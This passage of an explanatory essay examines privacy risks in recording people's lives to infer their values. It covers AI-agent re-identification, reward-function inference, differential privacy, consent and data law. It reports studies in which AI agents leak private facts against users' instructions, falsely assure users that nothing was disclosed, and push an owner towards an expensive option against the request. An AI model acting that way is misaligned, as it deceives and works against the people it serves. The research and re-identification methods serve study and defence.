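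Linking a unique pattern to a name used to require skilled work, but AI agents can now do much of it cheaply. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) simulated three weeks of location data around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers. Their agents worked out the two addresses, then searched public registers, company websites and social media. They named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. The process took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24 per person. The researchers judged that only 25 of the 43 could be identified from public information, so the agents correctly identified 72% of those people. Real leisure trips would have provided further clues, but the simulated ones were random.

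Written records can also reveal who wrote them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. An LLM agent then correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person for 25 others. All these users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

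In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into two profiles separated by a year. Their system matched about a third of the users, with 99% of its matches correct. Longer records also provide more to match. Among people who discussed films in different forums, the system linked 3.1% of those whose two profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more, with 90% of its matches correct.

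Once someone is identified from some details in a record, everything else in it can be tied to their name, including searches about illness, debt or a family crisis. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. They chose histories with recurring details about places, jobs or unusual interests, and the agent identified ten of the people. In separate tests with constructed data, one model linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though identifying people was not part of its task. Newer models can probably do better, unless their developers train them to refuse.

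### What someone could infer

Even someone who already knows that a record is Anna's can learn things from it that she never disclosed. Creţu and colleagues cite researchers who inferred people's wealth, personality and romantic partners from their communication patterns, and Lin and Cook's smart-home weights contained information about residents' cognitive health. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) points out that a personalised system has to infer what its user wants, so inference alone does not violate privacy. The harm depends on who makes the inference and what they do with it.

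Wrong inferences can also do harm. Suppose an insurer screens the movement records of 10,000 older customers, of whom 5% have early dementia. Its test detects 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 15% of the healthy customers, so it flags 400 people with dementia and 1,425 without it. The people with dementia lose the chance to decide when to tell anyone. Those wrongly flagged may pay higher premiums for an illness they don't have, and may never find out why, which makes the mistake difficult to contest.

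### Why someone might want a reward function

A record shows how Anna responded to past offers, and a reward function learned from it also predicts how she would respond to new ones. Suppose again that a coffee is worth three points to her and each euro is worth one, but that the coffee is worth five after a bad night. If each afternoon is a separate choice and we ignore the café's costs, the café earns the most from her by charging €2.56 on ordinary days and €3.93 after bad nights. An app that had her reward function and data on her sleep could set the price accordingly. A lender who knew how steeply Alice discounts could offer her a loan when she was least likely to think about repayment.

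The ambiguity of IRL is less of an obstacle to exploiting people than to helping them. The three reward functions that fitted Anna's coffee drinking equally well differed on whether she minded being tired, but they all predicted the same response to a bonus for drinking coffee. A company that only wants to sell her coffee can therefore use any of the three, while an assistant that wants to help her has to know which one is right.

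An exploiter also doesn't need to steal the reward function if an assistant acts on Anna's behalf, because an observer can apply IRL to the assistant. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested this attack in 24 small grid worlds. They trained agents with eight methods that add random noise to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal. An attacker who knew the grid and the agent's policy then tried to reconstruct the rewards. The error did not depend on the strength of the privacy setting, and was similar with no privacy at all. The noise therefore gave little protection, although some reconstructions that located the obstacles correctly also marked dead ends as rewarding.

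Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, explain why such noise is a poor defence. It makes reward functions with similar numbers hard to tell apart, but an observer may care more about which policies the person prefers. Acting more randomly doesn't hide this either. Chirra and colleagues consider an agent that randomises as much as possible while still earning a required minimum reward, which produces a Boltzmann-rational policy with lower rationality. They prove that an observer who sees the whole policy and uses maximum causal entropy IRL will recover a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. For example, an assistant that chose Anna's favourite shop 60% of the time instead of 95% would still reveal which shop she preferred.

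Their alternative is to mislead the observer by having the agent take some worse actions as if they were rewarding. In their tests, this hid the rewards better than earlier methods, and it guarantees the agent a minimum reward. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) had already found that deceptive policies made human observers less reliable at determining an agent's rewards. But Anna would have to accept an assistant that sometimes deliberately did things she didn't want.

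Shopping agents may reveal what a person would pay without any such calculation. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent discuss headphones with a seller's agent on behalf of fictional consumers. Each consumer's description suggested a maximum price between $50 and $500 without stating it. A separate model then estimated that maximum from the conversation. For each extra dollar a consumer would pay, the estimate rose by $1.00 on average, although individual estimates were off by an average of $48. Removing details such as the consumer's job from the transcript lowered the rise only to $0.93. When the agent instead received a budget with instructions to keep it secret, the rise was $0.21. The researchers wrote the descriptions to suggest particular budgets, so real customers may be harder to read.

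### What the usual protections cover

| Protection | What it protects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names | The person's identity, from casual readers | Identification from a few outside facts, sensitive inferences and the reward function |
| Processing on the person's own device | All three, from the provider, if nothing leaves the device | Access through the device, and whatever the assistant's actions reveal |
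| Federated learning | The recording, from direct collection by a central server | Reconstruction from the updates, and inferences from the shared model |
| Deleting raw data after fitting | The recording, from later theft or demands | Stored conclusions and the reward function |
| Differential privacy | One day or one person, within a stated limit | Anything outside that limit, and the original data if someone keeps them |

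In federated learning, many devices train a shared model. Each device uses its own data to calculate how the model should change, and sends only this update to a central server. The update can still reveal a great deal about a person, because in maximum causal entropy IRL it is the difference between the person's feature totals and the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that Anna has 0.48 coffees a day, and her phone sends an update of +0.30. A server that can calculate the prediction can add the two numbers to get her actual average, 0.78.

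*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a more powerful attack, which reconstructs entire sequences of observations and actions from the updates of agents such as robots. A sequence is much easier to reconstruct than isolated images because each moment resembles the next. One remedy is secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of many people's updates. According to the paper, though, such protections may require too much computation for devices that train in real time.

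Deleting the raw data can leave behind conclusions drawn from it. In their study of phone use, Shaikh and colleagues describe an online version of their system that discards each person's data after training on it but never resets its memory of written reasoning. In one of their illustrations, this memory includes a note that the user procrastinates heavily on writing papers. Deleting the screenshots would protect the user's messages but keep this note, which the user might find more embarrassing.

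### The privacy cost of a year

Differential privacy limits how much a release can change what an observer believes. Suppose d and d′ are two datasets that differ only in the information to be protected, such as one day of Anna's record. A random process M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(d′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε is the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna visited a clinic on Tuesday. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the release can raise this to at most 52.5%.

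Now suppose her phone releases a noisy summary of each day, with a privacy loss of 0.1 every time. One clinic visit affects only one summary, so its privacy loss stays at 0.1. A chronic illness could affect all 365. Under basic composition, the losses simply add up to 36.5. Advanced composition gives a lower limit by taking into account that the random noise is unlikely to favour the observer every day. For k releases, it is

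ε_total = ε √(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With δ at 10⁻⁶, this gives 10.0 + 3.8, or about 13.9.

| Privacy loss | Largest factor by which the odds can change, apart from δ | Highest probability after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 13.9 | About 1.1 million | 99.9999% |
| 36.5 | About 7 × 10¹⁵ | Practically 100% |

These are worst cases, and the summaries may reveal much less in practice. But a guarantee that lets the odds change by a factor of a million offers very little protection. To keep the year's privacy loss at 1 under advanced composition, each day's loss would have to be about 0.0096, which requires roughly ten times as much noise.

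Releasing one summary at the end of the year avoids the daily additions, but protecting the whole person remains difficult. Suppose the phone releases the number of days on which Anna drank coffee, with an ε of 1. A standard method hides any single day by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 days. To hide everything she did that year, the noise would need a standard deviation of 516 days, which makes a count between 0 and 365 useless. For an average over 10,000 people, the same protection would need noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.05 days. Differential privacy therefore works well for statistics about a population, but a guarantee for the whole person hides what is particular to Anna, which an assistant needs to know.

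Practical privacy methods often protect only part of a person's record. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) offers guarantees for single trajectories, so if each day is a trajectory, the stated guarantee covers one day. The trade-off between privacy and accuracy also affects other kinds of models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes attempts to reconstruct the training data of random forests, the kind of classifier that Lin and Cook used. Differential privacy made reconstruction harder, but it fully prevented leaks only when the forests' predictions were nearly useless.

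### The days that matter most

Noise does the most damage to evidence from rare events. Suppose Anna drank coffee on 175 days last year and took three days of unpaid leave to look after her mother. The noise that hides a single day has a standard deviation of 1.4 days, which is less than 1% of the coffee count but almost half of the unpaid-leave count. Those three days may reveal more about her values than all the coffees, because she gave up much more for them. They could also identify her to anyone who knew when she was away. Rare behaviour also identified people in the browsing data and in the AOL histories, where unusual project titles and competitions matched public records.

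This conflict has limits. Some rare days, such as one spent waiting for a cancelled flight, reveal little about a person's values. Ordinary days can also be informative if their circumstances vary. A record of Anna's coffee choices over sixty afternoons of random prices would show how much she cares about money without including anything unusual about her life. An assistant could also ask her about her mother instead of recording the visits, though her answer would be sensitive too.

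### If the record never leaves its owner

An assistant that serves only Anna doesn't have to release her record. It can learn from the three days of unpaid leave without adding noise, and privacy losses don't add up through daily releases. For a personal assistant, keeping the record private is a better solution than trying to make it safe to share.

Keeping the recording, the inferences and the reward function in one place means that a thief or malware might get all three. Encryption protects a locked device, but the assistant must be able to read the data while it works. A court could demand the record, and an abusive partner could force the user to unlock the device. Deleting old data would limit the damage. Older recordings are of little use for estimating tastes that have since drifted, so an assistant could discard them, though it would lose any rare events they contained.

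The provider may also have access through software updates, backups or computation that the device cannot handle. Shaikh and colleagues trained their models on machines they managed, but labelled the screenshots with Google's models, through a private service approved for health data. They suggest that a small model on the user's device could remove private details before sending anything to a larger one. They also expect training on the device to become practical as models get cheaper.

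Even an assistant that keeps its data private can reveal them through its actions. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested agents that learned a private fact on one website and then completed a task on another. The user had told them not to disclose personal details. In one task, agents could register the user for an event through a trade union or without naming any organisation. Agents that had read that the user belonged to the union chose it 90% of the time. Across 9,760 sessions, agents with a private fact revealed it through their choices 61.1% of the time. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

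That study used artificial websites, but agents in public use also leak information. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports that 34.6% of the agents on one platform revealed sensitive information about their owners, such as details of their health or finances. Agents that behaved more like their owners were slightly more likely to do so, which is a concern if a long record is meant to make an assistant more like its owner.

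Anna's own assistant could also use her record against her. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes an agent that infers its owner has a high income and suggests an expensive option, even though the owner asked for the cheapest. Keeping the record on her device would not prevent this, and a provider that earned a commission on her purchases would have little reason to correct it.

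## What would valid consent require?

Protecting Anna's record does not settle whether anyone should make it. The usual justification is that she agreed, but agreement is not always valid consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Research ethics boards look for much the same things. A survey can meet these conditions fairly easily, since Anna can see each question before she answers it, but all of them are harder to meet when the recording lasts for years.

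### Agreeing to the unknown

The phone screenshots that Shaikh and colleagues used show how a consent form can go out of date. They date from March and April 2021 and belong to a collection of about 170 million from 257 adults. Stanford's ethics board approved collecting and labelling the data. But the AI models that described people's actions and learned to predict the next ones came out years after the recording, so nobody could have told the participants in 2021 that a language model would write notes on their habits.

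A consent form can't list inferences that nobody has thought of, but it can restrict what a company does with them. Anna could allow her assistant to estimate how much she values sleep, money and time with colleagues, and forbid it to estimate her health or her politics. Even this would be hard to enforce, because an assistant that tracked only routines would still hold medical evidence, such as the bathroom habits in Lin and Cook's study. A regulator could more easily check whether the assistant had passed Anna's health risks to an insurer than whether it had inferred them.

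"Learning my values" is also too vague a purpose. The same reward function could help an assistant choose Anna's groceries, a café set the prices it charges her and a political campaign pick the advert most likely to sway her. The company could instead ask to use her phone to record when she buys coffee, what she pays and how she sleeps for twelve months, use the data to decide when to suggest decaf, and then delete it. Anna could understand that request and check whether the company had kept to it. But such a narrow record would reveal little about her other values, which show up when work, family, money and health compete. A broader record can reveal more about her values, but it makes her consent less specific. Separate permissions for different parts of her life would help, provided that she could refuse one and still use the rest of the assistant.

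### Renewing consent

Someone who agrees to five years of recording may feel differently by the third year. Carroll and colleagues ask which version of a person should count, and that question is easier to answer for consent. Anna's current wishes should determine whether the recording continues, whatever she wanted at the start.

Valid consent is harder to maintain when someone loses the ability to decide. Some of the older people in Lin and Cook's study already had cognitive impairment, and a person who understood such a study at the beginning might not understand it years later. Researchers could ask participants in advance what should happen in that case and who should decide. They could also stop recording if the sensors seem to distress the person.

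Medical researchers have developed dynamic consent, an approach that the legal scholar Jane Kaye and colleagues described in 2015. Participants use a website or app to see what researchers are doing with their data, respond to new requests and change earlier choices. CHRIS, a health study in northern Italy with more than 13,000 adult participants, has used dynamic consent since 2011. This shows that the approach can work on a large scale, but not that people understand more or choose better than they would with an ordinary form. CHRIS relies on occasional examinations and questionnaires, whereas a continuous record of daily life could generate new requests every week.

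People who receive too many consent requests may agree without reading them. Cookie banners are a discouraging precedent, and Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that EU member states now want fewer of them.

A simpler safeguard is to let permission expire. Recording could stop every three months unless the participant renews permission, so that ignoring the request counts as a no. If 95% renew each time, about two thirds will remain after two years, which would add to the bias that dropout causes. Someone other than the assistant should ask for renewal, because the assistant could pick a moment when Anna was pleased with it.

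### What withdrawal can undo

Under the GDPR, Anna can withdraw her consent at any time, and the company must then usually erase her data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. If a model serves only Anna, the company can delete it. Removing her record's influence from a shared model is more difficult, because the record has affected the weights used for everyone.

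In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so authorities have to assess each case. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete the models it had developed from users' photos, along with some of the photos.

The surest remedy when someone withdraws is to retrain the model without their data. If a shared model uses records from 10,000 people and 5% of them leave in a month, retraining after every departure would mean retraining about 17 times a day. Developers could divide the participants into 100 groups, train a smaller model on each and combine the models' predictions, so that each departure affects only one model. But if they processed withdrawals monthly, the 500 people leaving would typically come from about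 99 of the 100 groups, and nearly every model would need retraining.

Anna might also want to keep her assistant but remove what it learned from the months when her mother was ill. To retrain it without those months, the provider would need the rest of the raw record. It may have deleted that record to protect her, as the online system that Shaikh and colleagues describe would. The provider could save a copy of the model every month and return to the last one from before the illness, but the assistant would then lose everything it had learned since.

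### People who never agreed

Anna's record includes her mother's kitchen, her colleagues' messages and strangers on the bus. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which may cover a diary Anna keeps for herself. But in Ryneš (2014), the EU Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath. Camera glasses film public places all day. The exemption also does not cover a company that processes the video for Anna.

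Recording projects differ in how they treat people other than the user being recorded. Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video from Meta and a group of universities, relied on participants' consent and removed identifying details where the researchers considered it necessary. Shaikh and colleagues' data include screenshots of messaging, which show other people's words. They discuss the privacy of the phone users but not of the people who wrote to them.

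A New York startup called Shift offers free home cleaning to people who let it film the work with head-mounted cameras. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data* (2026), notes that the company reportedly anonymises personal data, but raises concerns about privacy and later misuse. The person who books the cleaning can agree to the filming, but the video may still show a flatmate's prescription.

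Blurring faces does little to protect someone who can be identified from context, such as Anna's mother. Removing her from the records would also remove some of the best evidence of what Anna cares about. As a compromise, Anna's device could record "visited a relative for two hours" and discard the pictures and words. Even that record could reveal an illness if the visits suddenly became frequent.

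Children cannot give valid consent to something this complicated, so their parents have to decide. 404 Media's *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI* cites a document for parents that describes a plan by University of Washington researchers. Teachers would wear cameras for up to 150 minutes a morning, on up to four visits in a month, and the researchers would use the video to develop AI models. One parent understood that children would be included unless their families opted out, but the university said it would include a classroom only if every child's parents gave permission.

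If every family in a class of 18 must agree, and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, all of them will agree only about 40% of the time. If families have to opt out instead, a parent who never opens the letter counts as agreeing. Requiring every family to agree can put pressure on the last one still refusing, so researchers should keep refusals confidential. Parents' permission also shouldn't be final, and someone whose record began at the age of four should be able to delete it as an adult. The GDPR's right to erasure is particularly relevant to people who agreed as children.

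### Recording at work and for pay

In April 2026 Meta announced that it was installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. The company wanted to train AI agents to do office work, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). It promised to use the data only to train models, not to assess performance.

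That is a fairly specific purpose, but employees initially could not opt out. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that the resulting AI systems would replace them. Meta was also planning to lay off 10% of its workforce, starting in May, which probably made it harder for employees to object.

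In June, Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to half an hour at a time. They could also request a permanent exclusion, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request. Later that month, the company halted the programme because sensitive data was exposed, as Stan reports in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). An engineer had found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta has indicated that participation will be optional if the programme returns.

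Factory workers may have less power to object. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in southern India, says she was told to wear a camera for the third time. She learned from the reporter that the video would train robots. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. Astha Kapoor, whose institute studies technology's effects on people, calls the practice exploitation. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many workers fear surveillance, job losses and a lack of legal protection.

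Consent is not necessarily freely given just because people are paid. Kirubakaran earns $90 a month for a six-day week, or roughly 38 cents an hour. An extra dollar an hour for wearing a camera would more than triple her pay, so she would find it very hard to refuse. But banning payment would also be unfair, because people would be giving companies valuable data for nothing. A better test of free consent is whether people who refuse keep their job, their normal pay and their standing with the manager.

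The seamstress Zhang Li (a pseudonym) received extra money. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("For 10 yuan an hour, she sold herself to robots"; 易, 2026) describes a Chinese garment factory that offered workers 10 yuan an hour to wear a camera while they did their usual jobs. Almost all of them agreed, and many did not care where the video went. Elsewhere, equipment rental can take up much of the pay. One Chinese company pays a basic rate of 20 yuan per usable hour of video, but renting the equipment costs 19 to 39 yuan a day. Someone who produces two usable hours in a day would have between 1 and 21 yuan left.

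Companies also recruit people to film work done outside factories. Micro1 expects its contractors to submit at least 10 hours of video a week of tasks such as cooking, cleaning and pet care, according to the Californian station KION. The staffing company Instawork pays market vendors in Bengaluru to wear cameras, but *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026) reports complaints about shifting pay. The startup Memories.ai pays gig workers for first-person video and says its customers include three frontier AI labs, according to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026). When a company resells recordings, the person wearing the camera may not know who will use them or what for.

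These programmes aim to teach machines how people move and use computers, not what they value. If an IRL model of Kirubakaran's working day left out her wage, its results would imply that she packs aprons because she likes it.

### The law in late 2026

The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. It gives scientific research more freedom, and recognises that people can consent to an area of research when researchers cannot yet describe every purpose. A university studying how people balance work and sleep could probably use this flexibility more easily than a company that wanted to "improve its services". The GDPR also treats consent as doubtful when the organisation asking for it has much more power than the person giving it, as an employer usually does.

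Stricter rules cover data that reveal health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. Organisations generally need explicit consent or another specific exception to process such data. In 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of private interests online. The Court held that the stricter rules also cover data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, as naming a partner can reveal a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, regular trips to a clinic could make Anna's location record health data. A profile of her values could reveal her political opinions or philosophical beliefs even more directly.

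The European Commission wants to relax some of these rules. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. The member states agreed their position on the rest on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

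The most relevant change is a proposed Article 88bis, which would let companies develop and run AI systems with personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", without requiring consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many companies already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed. In *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group noyb, its founder Max Schrems calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the rule would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data they entered decades ago. A limited right to object would remain.

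This could matter more for long records than any new recording project. A company that already holds fifteen years of Anna's searches and messages could try to learn from them without asking her. The stricter rules on sensitive data would still be an obstacle, although the Commission's proposal includes an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to keep them out. A project that set out to infer people's beliefs could hardly claim that exception. None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council.

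The AI Act mostly regulates what systems do with the data. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that seriously distort people's decisions, through manipulation or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Systems that monitor and evaluate workers count as high-risk, which brings further duties. An assistant that used Anna's reward function to raise the price of her coffee by a euro would probably not cause enough harm to be banned as manipulation.

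In the United States, much depends on the state:

| State law | Main requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Businesses may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and residents can restrict some uses of sensitive data | People mostly have to object afterwards |
| California's law on recording conversations | Everyone in a confidential conversation must agree to a recording | It does not cover conversations that people expect others to overhear |
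| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Companies need a written release to collect face geometry or voiceprints | Employers can make the release a condition of employment |
| Washington My Health My Data Act | Companies need consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service requires, including health facts inferred from other data | It does not protect people in their role as employees |
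| New York's law on electronic monitoring | Employers must give new employees written notice | Employees do not have to agree |

California's law also counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences or attitudes. So Anna could probably ask a company there to show her the reward function it had inferred.

### Small studies or large collections?

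One position is that researchers should collect long records only in small volunteer studies, and that all other records should stay on people's own devices. Valid consent is much more realistic under those conditions, because a researcher can explain the study to 200 people, answer their questions and notice when someone wants to leave. Exposing millions of people, and everyone around them, is also hard to justify for a benefit that no direct trial has yet shown.

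The opposing argument is that AI systems will infer people's preferences anyway, from worse evidence. Clicks partly record impulses, as the experiment on digital addiction showed. Public consultations and online feedback favour people who like to state their opinions. Anna might announce on New Year's Day that she is giving up coffee, then order one ten days later. Without records from earlier years, an assistant cannot tell whether this is a lapse in a serious effort or the usual end of a half-hearted one.

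That is a good reason to give Anna's own assistant a long memory, but a weaker reason to put everyone's records in one place. Pooling mainly helps by letting an assistant start from what similar people want, and a small study may be enough for that. In the earlier pooling example, with decaf as a comparison, 400 volunteers would be enough to estimate the group's average loss from a tired day with a standard error of about 0.05 points. The estimate could still be wrong for groups that rarely volunteer, and 400 people would include very few with unusual illnesses or ways of life. Researchers could recruit more people from those groups without recording the whole population.

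A rule that restricted only new studies would also let companies keep the records they already hold. Platforms could go on using years of users' clicks to increase engagement, while independent researchers would find it harder to learn whether those users regretted the time they spent. Limits on collection would therefore have to cover the reuse of existing records too, but the proposed Article 88bis would give companies more freedom to reuse them.
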